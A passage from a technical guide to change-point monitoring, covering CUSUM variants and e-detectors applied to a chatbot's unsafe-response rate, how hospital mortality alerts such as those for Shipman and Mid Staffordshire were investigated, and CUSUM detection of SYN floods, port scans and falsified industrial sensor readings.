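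*Regression adjustment* replaces the fixed baseline with an expected value for each measurement, estimated from past data on the time of day, the topic or whatever else predicts it. For a numerical stream, CUSUM runs on the difference between the actual and expected values. For yes-or-no data, it uses scores based on a change in the odds, a method hospitals use for patients with different risks. If the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a flag on a security prompt adds 0.59 and an unflagged response subtracts 0.104, compared with 0.68 and 0.010 for an ordinary prompt. The total then tends to fall at baseline, whatever the mix of prompts.

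The regression is also an estimate, so the earlier warnings apply. Gandy and Kvaløy tested their threshold adjustment on a regression with three predictors, and it worked about as well as in the simple case. They bootstrapped the regression by resampling whole cases, keeping each outcome with its predictors.

The regression should use only predictors that a chatbot fault cannot alter, such as the prompt or the hour. If a faulty update makes the chatbot write longer answers, and longer answers are more often unsafe, adjusting for answer length will remove part of the change the monitor is meant to detect.

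Another way to remove movements that parallel streams share is to compare the streams with each other. Mathieu and colleagues divided each observatory's count by the median count across all observatories at that time. This cancels the sun's cycle, and a few faulty observatories barely move the median. A company could compare each of its 50 topics with the median topic in the same way, but it would miss any change that affected all the topics equally.

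The riskiest repair is a baseline that updates itself, such as the average of the last w measurements. After a lasting shift, the average starts to include shifted measurements, and once w have arrived the shift has vanished from view. For a shift of δ, the total gains at most about

w(δ − k)² / (2δ)

before the baseline catches up. With δ = 1 and k = 0.5, that is w/8. A window of 20 gives an expected gain of 2.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 5 will usually miss the shift for good. A window of 400 gives 50, which is ample.

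Slow drifts go undetected even when the baseline is averaged over a long window. If the mean rises by 0.005 standard deviations per measurement, the average of the last 100 measurements lags behind it by only about 0.25 standard deviations, which is less than k. The mean can therefore rise by five standard deviations over 1,000 measurements without the CUSUM total climbing steadily. Mathieu and colleagues used a long moving average to remove slow changes in each observatory's level, and they acknowledge that the levels drifted over several years and may deserve monitoring themselves.

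Leaving a gap between the baseline window and the present helps detect sudden shifts. If the window ends 50 measurements ago, a shift doesn't affect the baseline for its first 50 measurements, during which the total is expected to rise by 25. The team can also stop updating the baseline while the total is high. Neither precaution is enough to detect slow drift, which also requires an occasional comparison with a fixed baseline.

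### Skewed and unknown distributions

Response times, costs and many risk scores have a long tail of high values. Suppose the measurements follow an exponential distribution, standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upward CUSUM's ARL0 is 186, a fifth of what it is for normal data, so it raises false alarms too often. The downward CUSUM's ARL0 is above 280,000, so its threshold is much too high and it detects falls more slowly than it could.

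With plenty of baseline data, the bootstrap can set a separate threshold for each direction. If the measurements are independent, it resamples them one at a time instead of in blocks. In simulations with a target ARL0 of 200, *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) found that a conventional CUSUM missed the target on right-skewed data, while the bootstrap versions came within one standard error of it. The bootstrap must draw from the actual data for this to work. When Gandy and Kvaløy drew from a fitted normal curve instead, their adjustment failed on exponential data.

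*Rank-based* charts avoid the problem by throwing away the sizes of the measurements. A sequential-rank CUSUM records only where each new measurement stands among all those so far. As long as the measurements are independent and nothing has changed, the 40th measurement is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 40, whatever the distribution. Its standardised score is

(r − (t + 1)/2) / √((t² − 1)/12)

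where r is the rank and t the number of measurements. One table of thresholds therefore serves every stream of continuous measurements, and Lombard and Hawkins point out that these charts need no baseline estimates at all.

Ranks also make the chart resistant to outliers, since no score can exceed about 1.7, but this limit means that an enormous jump counts for little more than a large one. Because the comparison group keeps growing, measurements taken after an early shift are soon compared mostly with other shifted measurements, as in a self-starting CUSUM. Ranks don't help with correlated data either.

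A milder fix is *median-based standardisation*, which replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) divided by 1.35. This limits the effect of old incidents in the baseline. Suppose 5% of the baseline measurements come from a forgotten outage and lie ten standard deviations too high. They raise the estimated mean by 0.5 standard deviations and more than double the estimated standard deviation. A real shift of one standard deviation then has an average z of only 0.21, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 will hardly ever detect it. With median-based standardisation, the average z is 0.88.

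Standardising by the median doesn't correct for skewness, because the mean and median of skewed data differ. For exponential data, median-based z values average 0.38 instead of zero, which offsets most of a reference value of 0.5. A team that uses this method should re-centre the scores or choose k and h from simulated run lengths.

### A shift of unknown size

A CUSUM designed for one shift is slower to detect others. Running several in parallel is one answer, and the *generalised likelihood ratio*, or GLR, takes the idea to its limit. For every possible starting point, it estimates the shift from the data since then and scores the evidence for a shift of exactly that size. With normal data the score is

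n × (average z)² / 2

where n is the number of measurements since the starting point, and the statistic is the highest score over all starting points.

In the earlier worked example, the seven measurements after the shift average 1.14, which gives a GLR score of 4.6. The ordinary CUSUM total was almost as high, at 4.5, because its assumed shift of 1 was nearly right. But the outlier of 3.2 at the third measurement has a GLR score of 5.1 on its own, which is higher than the score for the real shift. GLR can fit a shift of exactly the outlier's size to that single measurement, so it reacts more strongly to outliers than CUSUM does and needs a higher threshold.

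GLR also takes a lot of computation, because every new measurement requires a new estimate for every starting point. In practice, monitors search only a recent window. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, measured how much longer detection takes when the new rate is unknown. They simulated coin flips whose chance of heads rises from 50% to 60%, with an ARL0 of 500. A CUSUM given the new rate had a worst average delay of 91 flips. GLR, given only that the new rate lay between 51% and 99%, had a worst average delay of 124.

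An *adaptive CUSUM* keeps the simple update but estimates the likely shift, δ̂, from recent measurements, for example with a weighted average. It then scores the next measurement, z, as δ̂(z − δ̂/2). Designers usually set a minimum for δ̂ so that the monitor stays sensitive to the smallest shift worth acting on. The estimate must use only earlier measurements. Otherwise, δ̂ can be fitted to the same measurement it is used to score, as happens in GLR.

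### E-detectors: betting against "no change"

All these repairs need either a model of the baseline or enough clean data to simulate it. The e-detectors of Shin and colleagues need much less. For the chatbot, we only need to know that before any change, the next response never has more than a 2% chance of being flagged, given everything that came before.

Suppose a gambler bets that the rate has risen. Each flagged response multiplies the stake by 2, and each unflagged one multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. If the chance of a flag is 2%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1. On average, the gambler loses money if the chance is lower than 2% and makes money if it is higher.

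Since nobody knows when a change will come, the gambler opens a new one-dollar bet at every response and keeps all the earlier bets open. Here are the first four responses, of which the second and third are flagged.

| Response | Mark | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Richest bet | Sum of all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 0.98 | | | | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | unsafe | 1.96 | 2.00 | | | 2.00 | 3.96 |
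| 3 | unsafe | 3.92 | 4.00 | 2.00 | | 4.00 | 9.92 |
| 4 | safe | 3.84 | 3.92 | 1.96 | 0.98 | 3.92 | 10.70 |

The CUSUM version of the e-detector tracks the richest bet. There is no need to store the others, because the richest bet M follows from its last value:

Mₜ = Lₜ × max(Mₜ₋₁, 1)

Here L is the multiplier for the new response. The logarithm of M is the CUSUM total, in the variant that can go below zero. The sum of all bets is the Shiryaev–Roberts total.

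The monitor raises an alarm when the richest bet reaches 1/α dollars, and its ARL0 is then at least 1/α. By the time of an alarm at response N, the gambler has put in N dollars. Because the bets are fair or losing, their total value at the alarm is, on average, at most the average of N, however the gambler decides when to stop. That total includes the richest bet, so it is at least 1/α. The average of N, which is ARL0, must therefore also be at least 1/α.

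This argument doesn't require independent responses or a constant rate, as long as the bets stay fair or losing. Formally, an e-detector is any non-negative statistic whose expected value, at any stopping time before a change, is at most the expected number of measurements so far.

The same construction works for scores with an unknown distribution. If a harm score x lies between 0 and 1 and its baseline average is never above m, the multiplier

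1 + λ(x/m − 1)

averages at most 1 for any λ between 0 and 1. A larger λ is a bolder bet. With m = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, a score of 0 multiplies the stake by 0.8 and a score of 1 multiplies it by 2.8.

If the size of the shift is unknown, the gambler divides each dollar among bets designed for different shifts. Splitting it equally among targets of 3%, 4% and 8% wins at least a third of what putting the whole dollar on any one of them would have won. By the first-order formula, this delays detection of a rise to 4% by at most about 140 responses. Wang and Xie note that the number of bets needed depends on the threshold and on how far the possible changes lie from the baseline. GLR instead picks whichever bet was best in hindsight, which breaks the guarantee because nobody could have placed that bet in advance.

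### What the guarantee costs

Guaranteeing an ARL0 of a million responses requires the chatbot's most valuable bet to reach a million dollars, a threshold of 13.8 on the log scale. If the baseline is exactly as assumed, a threshold of 8.5 is enough. The guarantee raises the average delay from 980 responses to about 1,650.

Most of that loss comes from tracking only the richest bet. When the baseline rate is exactly 2%, the sum of all bets equals, on average, the total amount staked, and a single response can at most double it. A monitor that raises an alarm when the sum reaches a million therefore has an ARL0 between one million and about two million, compared with about 200 million for the richest bet at the same threshold. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum whenever the threshold is 1/α, since it has the same guarantee and never raises its alarm later than the richest bet does.

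Their basketball example shows the difference. They monitored the Cleveland Cavaliers' points margins from 2010 to 2018 for a change from an average of −1 or less to more than 1, with an ARL0 of at least 1,000 games. The team improved in the season that began in late 2014, when LeBron James returned. The sum raised an alarm in March 2015, but the richest bet did not until February 2016. The team was already well known to have improved, so the example is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

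The method still assumes that the bound on the baseline is true, not just a good estimate. If the chatbot's real rate is 2.1%, each bet grows by 0.1% per response on average, and after 1,000 responses its expected value is 2.8 dollars instead of one. A cautious team can set the bound at 2.2%, but evidence for a rise to 4% then builds up more slowly, making the first-order delay about 30% longer. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, a study of generative AI, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the baseline average from a calibration set, so the guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large set.

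The chance that the next response is flagged, given the earlier results, must also stay within the 2% bound at every moment. A flag rate that peaks at 3% each week breaks the bound, even if the weekly average is below 2%. Sampling two responses from each conversation also breaks it, because after one response is flagged, the chance that the next is flagged is far above 2%. In either case, the team has to raise the bound, sample differently, or let the bound vary with the hour and those earlier results.

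## Acting on an alarm

An alarm shows only that recent measurements fit the baseline badly, even when a team has set the baseline and threshold carefully. It doesn't identify the cause or show that anyone is at fault. The alarm may be false, the data may be wrong, the mix of people or prompts may have changed, or the service may have got worse.

The chance that an alarm is false depends partly on how often real changes happen. If the chatbot has a false alarm every 160 days and a real change every 100 days, about four in ten alarms are false. If real changes come once every three years, almost nine in ten are false.

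Much of the evidence on how to respond to an alarm comes from hospitals. Since 2007, a unit at Imperial College London has run CUSUMs on deaths from 122 diagnoses and procedures at England's general hospital trusts (a trust runs one or more hospitals). The unit calls its alarms "alerts". *National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 154 alerts from 2011 to 2013 that the regulator, the Care Quality Commission, asked trusts to investigate. The trusts gave these explanations, in which "coding" means recording diagnoses and treatments in standard codes.

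| Trust's explanation | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 (33%) |
| Problems in both care and coding | 55 (36%) |
| Coding errors only | 22 (14%) |
| Unusual mix of patients | 3 (2%) |
| No improvement needed | 17 (11%) |
| No review, or no cause stated | 6 (4%) |

The trusts found problems in care after 69% of these alerts, but thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25%. The 69% is hard to interpret because the reviewers knew about the alert and nobody reviewed similar patients at trusts without one. Cecil and colleagues mention an earlier study that found avoidable deaths at every sampled hospital, so reviewers who look for faults will often find some, whether or not those faults caused the alert.

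### Six steps

A reasonable procedure, with the cheapest checks first, is:

1. Check that the data are correct.
2. Estimate when the change began.
3. Check whether the stream still covers the same kinds of people or cases.
4. Look for the shift in data that played no part in the alarm.
5. Involve more people and take stronger measures as the evidence grows.
6. Restart the chart or give it a new baseline.

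If the possible harm is serious, the team can take a reversible precaution, such as going back to the previous model version, before it finishes the checks.

For the chatbot, the most useful data check is to run the current classifier on stored responses from the baseline period. If it now flags 4% of them instead of 2%, the classifier has changed, and the chatbot may be behaving as it did before. The team should also look for duplicated or missing records.

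Checking for recording artefacts and differences between patients can resolve many alarms. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how the English regulator first made these checks internally for each hospital alert. Of 85 alerts in the year from August 2007, it took up 42 with the trust concerned.

The measurement after the total's last zero gives a first estimate of when the shift began, and the team can look for model releases, policy changes and new groups of users around that date. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* instead fits a Bayesian model after the alarm to get a probability for each possible date. People reviewing individual cases need to look at the right period. In the hospital study, nine of the 140 reviews of patients' notes covered a period outside the alert.

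### Allowing for each patient's risk

A surgeon who starts to accept sicker patients will have more deaths without operating any worse. The risk-adjusted CUSUM, which Stefan Steiner and colleagues published in 2000, allows for this by scoring each outcome according to the patient's predicted risk.

In the heart operations Steiner's team studied, the main predictor of that risk was the Parsonnet score, which combines 13 facts about the patient with three about the surgery.

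Suppose a surgeon's patients used to have a 5% risk of death, but the next 50 each have a 20% risk. Ten of them die, the number expected at that risk. The table compares two charts designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, one that still assumes a 5% risk and one that uses the patients' actual risk.

| Assumed risk | Each death adds | Each survival subtracts | Net change after 10 deaths and 40 survivals |
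|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.644 | 0.049 | +4.5 |
| 20% | 0.511 | 0.182 | −2.2 |

The unadjusted total passes 3.4, the limit Steiner and Woodall used in their simulations, and raises an alarm about a surgeon who did nothing wrong. The adjusted scores add up to a negative number, so the adjusted total tends to return to zero.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a similar risk-adjusted test with Massachusetts's public reports on hospitals, using 23,020 heart-bypass admissions from 2002 to 2007. The test flagged six of 83 hospital-years across three hospitals, while the state had flagged five across two hospitals. Both methods are based on deaths, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the flagged hospitals gave poor care.

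### Bristol, Shipman and the other doctors

Inquiries into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and into the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman both asked whether statistics could have given a warning. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) retrospectively applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the records.

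An alarm about operations on babies in Bristol between 1984 and 1995 could have come after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, presumably because the register supplied national death rates for comparison. The same analysis of results from a team of London heart surgeons showed no significant deviation.

A CUSUM alarm for Shipman would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the records and comparison group used. Police arrested him in 1998, so these choices determined whether the alarm came 13 years before his arrest or one. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, put the earlier alarm at the end of 1985, when he had already killed 64 of the 260 people whom the inquiry later listed as confirmed or probable victims. They stress that this alarm was only theoretical, because death rates for individual family doctors were not then available.

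The inquiry also commissioned a pilot study to find out how many innocent doctors such a system would flag. *Following Shipman* (2003) applied CUSUM to deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Shipman and 32 others crossed the threshold on a chart designed to detect an increase of two standard deviations in mortality, and Shipman and 11 others did so on a chart designed to detect an increase of four. England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors, so at the same rates a national system would have flagged roughly 290 to 860 other doctors over seven years.

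Billett, Kendall and Old (2005), in *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*, followed up five of the 11 GPs and confirmed that their patients' death rates were high, at 45% to 139% above the county average after adjustment for age and sex. The likely reason was that these GPs looked after many nursing-home residents. Death rates were higher for GPs with a larger share of their patients' deaths in nursing homes (correlation 0.95), though the sample was only five GPs.

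Two experienced doctors also read the notes of 153 of the dead patients and found no evidence of poor practice. In 39 cases, neither doctor was sure they would have issued a death certificate. These deaths at first looked different from the rest, but only because of incomplete notes. Billett and colleagues call the work time-consuming and costly.

*An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality* (Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues, 2004) examined two more flagged doctors, in the West Midlands. According to Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, these doctors were again flagged because of blameless work, such as looking after elderly people in care homes.

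Billett and colleagues warn that an unusual mix of patients may explain a high death rate without showing that the patients received good care, because care in nursing homes can itself be poor. Similarly, if the chatbot's flagged rate rises because more teenagers are using it, more unsafe responses are reaching teenagers even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

The reviewers in West Sussex knew which doctors were under investigation and had no other doctors' notes for comparison. A chatbot team can easily avoid both problems by mixing responses from before and after the estimated onset, hiding the dates, and asking reviewers to judge them all.

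### Confirming the shift with fresh data

Confirming an alarm requires new measurements, because the ones that triggered it were in effect selected for being high. A false alarm happens only when chance produces a run of high measurements, and such a run looks much like the start of a real shift of the size the chart was designed to detect.

The chatbot's team normally samples only 1% of responses, so within minutes it can draw 2,000 recent ones that the CUSUM has not scored. These would contain about 40 flags if the flag rate is 2% and about 80 if it is 4%. If the team treats 60 or more flags as confirming the alarm, its chance of being wrong is less than 1% at either rate.

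Hospitals have usually counted every patient already, so to get more data after an alarm they have to wait for new patients. In *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) followed deaths after 172 alerts at 93 trusts. The table gives their monthly averages for the diagnosis or procedure behind each alert, and the ratio of actual to expected deaths.

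| Period | Deaths per month | Expected deaths per month | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 months before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last 3 months before the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Months 1 to 3 after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| Months 4 to 6 after | 2.21 | 1.81 | 1.22 |
| Months 10 to 12 after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |
| Months 22 and 23 after | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.06 |

The biggest drop, from 1.89 to 1.29, came in the first three months. But letters telling trusts about alerts typically took three months to arrive, so they can't have caused most of that drop.

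One likely cause is *regression to the mean*. Alerts tend to come when deaths are unusually high, partly by chance, and the chance part usually doesn't last. This happens even when there is a real problem. Cecil and colleagues estimate that chance alone would produce about 49 alerts over the study period, or 19% of the 255 the system generated. They think the true share may be higher, because the estimate assumes that all trusts have the same underlying mortality. Another possible cause is that trusts noticed the deaths themselves and acted before the letter came, and visits to some hospitals supported this.

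The study's main result is a 61% fall in the relative risk of death over nine months, but the ratios in the table fall by only about 40%. The gap probably arises because the model measures the fall from where deaths would have been if they had kept rising by 5% a month, as they did before the alert. The model's estimate is 38% with no allowance for a delay. Extending the earlier rise by nine months accounts for nearly all of the difference between 38% and 61%.

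Better care could partly explain the slower decline after the letters arrived, but there was no comparison group to test this. The researchers also left out repeat alerts, which may have excluded some of the most persistent problems. They conclude that it is difficult to infer any causal effect, but Imperial's submission to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research, presents lower mortality rates as a result of the alerts.

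### Escalation and the case of Mid Staffordshire

At Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital, an early explanation held up an investigation. Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* reports that in 2005/06 the trust had 27% more deaths than expected for its mix of patients. Digital Health's *Data blindness* reports that the Dr Foster unit, which runs the Imperial system, raised four alerts about the trust between July 2007 and March 2008, and that the Healthcare Commission, then the regulator, raised three more.

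Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues later plotted the trust's stroke deaths on a CUSUM with two thresholds, 3 for a warning and 5 for an alarm. Deaths were about as expected for the first nine quarters, from April 2005. The CUSUM passed the warning threshold in the third quarter of 2007 and the alarm threshold in the first quarter of 2008. The dates were the same whether they compared the trust with its own past or with other trusts.

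The board at first blamed coding errors, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010). This was plausible because expected deaths depend on how ill patients appear in the records. If staff leave out a patient's other illnesses, the expected number is too low and the actual deaths look excessive. CHKS, another provider of hospital statistics, did not find the trust to be an outlier on its own measure, according to Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013).

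After the trust repeatedly gave this explanation, the Commission opened an investigation in March 2008. It interviewed patients and staff, and found very poor emergency care and wards where patients went unwashed, unfed and without their medicines. It concluded that more patients than expected had died over three years. Imperial College London says its alerts helped to trigger the inspection.

The alerts from 2011 to 2013 show why coding errors are a poor reason to stop investigating. Trusts found coding problems after 77 of the 154 alerts, but in 55 of those cases they also found problems in care. Trusts can easily test whether coding explains an alert by having independent coders recode a sample of patients' notes and analysts recalculate the expected deaths, while someone else visits the wards. If expected deaths don't rise enough to account for the alert, coding doesn't explain it.

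Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues distinguish two uses of an alarm. At the exploratory stage, it is a reason to look more closely at a stream. At the confirmatory stage, after careful checks of the data, the figures can serve as evidence in a formal review if they are extreme enough.

A monitor can use a different threshold for each stage. For the chatbot, it could start the automatic data checks when the CUSUM crosses a lower threshold of 6.2, and call in a person when it crosses the main threshold of 8.5. The CUSUM would cross the lower threshold by chance alone about once every ten days. After a rise to 4%, the checks would start about 40 minutes before the main alarm.

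Responding to an alarm can take much longer than detecting the shift. In the hospital system, the regulator usually opened its case six months after the total crossed the threshold and closed it after nine. A chatbot's CUSUM that detects a shift in two and a half hours is of little use if nobody reads the alarm over the weekend. The team should decide in advance who will respond, how soon, and who can withdraw a model version.

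Monitoring teams should also decide what a repeat alarm means. At Mid Staffordshire, several alerts combined with poor answers led to the investigation. But from 2011 to 2013, the regulator pursued only 44% of alerts that followed another for the same condition at the same trust within a year, compared with 79% of other alerts. Some repeats may not have been pursued because an earlier investigation was still under way. Trusts also reported problems in care less often after repeat alerts (52%) than after single alerts (75%), though only 27 cases involved repeats.

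### Restarting the chart

If nobody resets the total after an alarm, it keeps climbing while the problem lasts. At 10,000 sampled responses a day and a 4% flagged rate, the chatbot's total gains about 79 a day. If a repair takes three days, the total reaches about 246. It then takes almost four more days at a 2% flagged rate to fall below the threshold of 8.5, and the monitor can't give a useful new alarm during that time.

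How to restart depends on what the investigation found.

| Finding | What to do with the chart |
|---|---|
| False alarm | Reset the total to zero and keep the baseline |
| Faulty data | Correct the data and recalculate the total from before the fault |
| Different mix of people or prompts | Adjust the expected values and recalculate |
| Real change, now repaired | Restart at half the threshold to test the repair |
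| Real change that the team accepts | Estimate a new baseline |
| No cause found | Reset the total to zero and watch for a second alarm |

After a reset, the total contains only data collected since then, so a quick second alarm is strong evidence of a lasting shift. If the chatbot's rate is still 4%, the second alarm will usually come within a few hours. If the rate is 2%, the chance of an alarm in the first day is about 1%.

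Imperial doesn't send a trust a repeat alert within nine months of an earlier one. This gives the trust time to respond, but could also leave it unaware that the problem has continued. The regulator still receives a copy of every alert.

A new baseline needs data from a long enough period. In 2004, the government set hospitals targets for reducing infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, based on each trust's cases in a single year. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues describe one trust, Taunton and Somerset, that had 37 cases in 2002/03 but only 23 in 2003/04, the baseline year. It then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target in three of the next four years. The researchers recommend averaging over several periods or, if only one is available, adjusting it for regression to the mean.

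Measurements taken between the estimated onset of the shift and the alarm tend to be too high, so they are a poor basis for a new baseline. The team should use only measurements taken after the alarm.

A new baseline can also make a harmful level look normal. If the chatbot's rate settles at 3% and the team adopts that as its baseline, later alarms will signal only a rise above 3%. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues deal with this by running a second CUSUM against a barely tolerable level. If the chatbot's team fixes that level at 2.5%, the second chart will keep raising alarms while the rate stays at 3%, whatever baseline the first chart uses.

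## Alerting on network and industrial-control data

Raw data from a computer network or chemical plant can't go directly into a CUSUM, unlike the death counts hospitals already keep. Engineers first have to find a quantity that stays near a fixed level in normal operation and moves when an attack begins, which is most of the design work.

### Turning packets into a stream

A SYN flood is an attack that stops a server from accepting new connections. To open a TCP connection, a client sends a packet called a SYN. The server replies and holds a place in a queue, typically for up to 75 seconds, until the client confirms. If an attacker sends many SYNs with forged return addresses, no confirmations come, the queue fills up, and the server drops everyone else's requests.

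The number of SYNs, the packets that open connections, is a poor stream to monitor because SYNs arrive in bursts and their number varies with the time of day. *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and Shin, 2002) also uses the packets that end connections. A normal connection closes with a FIN, or sometimes with an RST, which aborts it. Openings and closings therefore rise and fall together in normal traffic, while a flood adds openings without closings.

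Their detector runs on the router between a local network and the internet. Every 20 seconds it updates the total

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (Sₜ − Fₜ)/F̄ₜ − k)

where Sₜ is the number of openings, Fₜ the number of closings and F̄ₜ a running average of the closings. The router counts closings over a window that starts ten seconds after the one for openings, because most connections at the time lasted 12 to 19 seconds. It counts only three in four RSTs as closings. Some RSTs abort a connection whose SYN passed the same way, but others answer stray packets and have no matching SYN. Counting them all would hide part of a flood, and counting none would cause false alarms.

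Dividing by F̄ₜ lets the same settings work on networks of different sizes. A gap of 500 packets is large for a small office but trivial for a big university. The division expresses the gap as a share of normal closings, which is normally close to zero at any site. A flood is unlikely to raise this running average enough to hide the attack, because it adds SYNs but leaves the number of closings largely unchanged.

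Wang and colleagues used a nonparametric CUSUM rather than one based on a log-likelihood ratio because they doubted that any simple model of the traffic would hold. In the early 1990s connection requests had roughly followed a Poisson process, but web traffic made them bursty, and their statistics came to depend on the load and the time scale. A nonparametric CUSUM needs only a stream whose mean is below k before the attack and above k during it, and mild conditions on extreme values and on how fast dependence fades. Its drawback is that the designer no longer has an exact ARL0 or a proof of optimality. In theory, the time between false alarms still grows exponentially with the threshold, but the theory doesn't give its length for a particular network.

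### Detection times for SYN floods

Wang and colleagues could use coarse settings, k = 1 and h = 1, at a router near the victim because the whole flood passes through it. They chose k = 0.2 and h = 0.6 for a router near an attacker, which carries only the part of the flood that comes from its own network.

They derived these thresholds from a target delay instead of a target ARL0. If an attack raises the mean to at least 2k, the total climbs by at least k per period, so with k = 0.2, a delay of three periods gives h = 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. They therefore had to check the false-alarm rate on traffic recorded at Digital Equipment Corporation, Harvard and the University of North Carolina between 1995 and 2000.

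There were no false alarms, but the recordings total less than four hours, so even a detector averaging one false alarm every hour and a half would have some chance of producing none. The CUSUM total is more reassuring, because it was zero most of the time and its occasional bursts stayed far below the threshold.

They mixed simulated ten-minute floods into the North Carolina traffic to measure detection times. The detector near the victim caught a flood of 500 SYNs per second within one 20-second period. That is the lowest rate that overwhelms an unprotected server. The table gives the results for a router near an attacker.

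| Flood, in SYNs per second | Share of floods detected | Mean time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 70% | 8.1 minutes |
| 35 | 100% | 5.8 minutes |
| 40 | 100% | 3.1 minutes |
| 50 | 100% | 1.6 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | 1 minute |
| 80 | 100% | 36 seconds |
| 100 | 100% | 20 seconds |

This network normally closed about 188 connections per second, so with k = 0.2 the total shouldn't climb steadily unless a flood exceeds about 38 SYNs per second. The detector caught slightly slower floods than this, perhaps because normal traffic already had a few more openings than closings. The University of Auckland's network was smaller, and the limit there was 5 SYNs per second.

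The gap between openings and closings can also widen without an attack. When a popular server goes down, its clients resend their SYNs, and a growing number of long-lived connections also widens the gap. Anyone who gets an alarm should check for both.

*Change-Point Monitoring for the Detection of DoS Attacks*, by Wang, Zhang and Shin, later presented the method as a more general monitor of protocol behaviour. Other change-point detectors for network attacks learn from the traffic as it arrives, so they adapt to different loads and patterns of use. Their developers tested them in a network simulator and on real SYN floods.

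The 2002 results demonstrate the design well, but they are a poor guide to today's false-alarm rates because much web traffic now uses the QUIC protocol, which opens connections without SYNs, and connection lengths have changed. A team using this detector should set k and h from its own recent traffic.

### Port scans, where there is no onset to find

Before an attack, intruders often run a port scan, trying many addresses on a network to find vulnerable servers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes a detector based on the fact that most of a scanner's attempts fail because it doesn't know which addresses are in use.

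One scan detector runs Wald's sequential test separately on each remote source instead of a CUSUM. A scanner typically scans from its first contact with the network, so there is no earlier period of normal behaviour and no change point to find. The detector only has to decide whether each source is a scanner.

The test uses a source's first connection attempt to each local address. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of these attempts succeed for a legitimate visitor and 20% for a scanner, so each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 and each success divides it by 4. For error rates of about 1%, the detector flags the source when the ratio reaches 99 and clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99. Since 4³ is 64 and 4⁴ is 256, it flags a source once its failures outnumber its successes by four.

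They compared the test with the scan detectors in two widely used security systems, Bro and Snort, on a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Bro flagged a source after it tried 20 different addresses, and Snort flagged one that tried five within a minute.

| Detector | Flagged sources that were scanners | Scanners that it flagged | Mean number of addresses tried before the flag |
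|---|---|---|---|
| Wald's test | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 100% | 15% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 62% | 13% | 14.1 |

The comparison is biased towards Wald's test. Nobody knew for certain which sources were scanners, so Jung and colleagues counted a source as a likely scanner if at least 80% of the local hosts it tried were unreachable. The test measures nearly the same property, and they admit that the argument is almost circular.

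The speed comparison is better supported. Wald's test caught all 121 scanners that Bro had identified, after four addresses on average instead of 21. It also flagged 30 of the 2,811 sources classed as benign, and 29 of those 30 were web crawlers and proxies. Crawlers do scan the site, so whether to block them is a policy question.

Alsaleh and van Oorschot re-examined the method in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* because hosts and services on many networks now come and go. The test wrongly flags about 0.4% of legitimate visitors when 80% of their attempts succeed, but about 16% when outages cut the success rate to 60%.

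Wald's test also has a disadvantage compared with CUSUM, because the detector in the evaluation stopped testing a source once it had reached a decision. If it classified a computer as normal on the first day and a worm infected that computer months later, it would miss the change. CUSUM would suit that case better because it keeps monitoring for changes.

### Sensor readings in an industrial plant

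An industrial control system reads sensors and adjusts valves and pumps in response. An intruder who falsifies the readings can make the controller drive the plant into a dangerous state. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues argue in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011) that intruders can hide their software more easily than its physical effects. They were writing soon after the discovery of Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers and concealed the changes.

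A raw pressure reading is an awkward stream, because the pressure changes whenever the controller adjusts a valve. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore used a model of the plant to predict each reading from the plant's estimated state and the commands sent to it. They ran a CUSUM on the gap:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + |measured − predicted| − k)

The absolute value lets one total detect readings that are too high or too low. As with the SYN floods, they chose a nonparametric CUSUM, but here the reason is that an intruder can send any readings, so the distribution after the change is unknown and can't be put into a likelihood ratio.

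They tested it on a simulated chemical reactor that normally runs at a pressure of 2,700 kPa and becomes unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Falsified readings from the pressure sensor could push the reactor past that limit, but this took at least ten hours, so they could set high thresholds.

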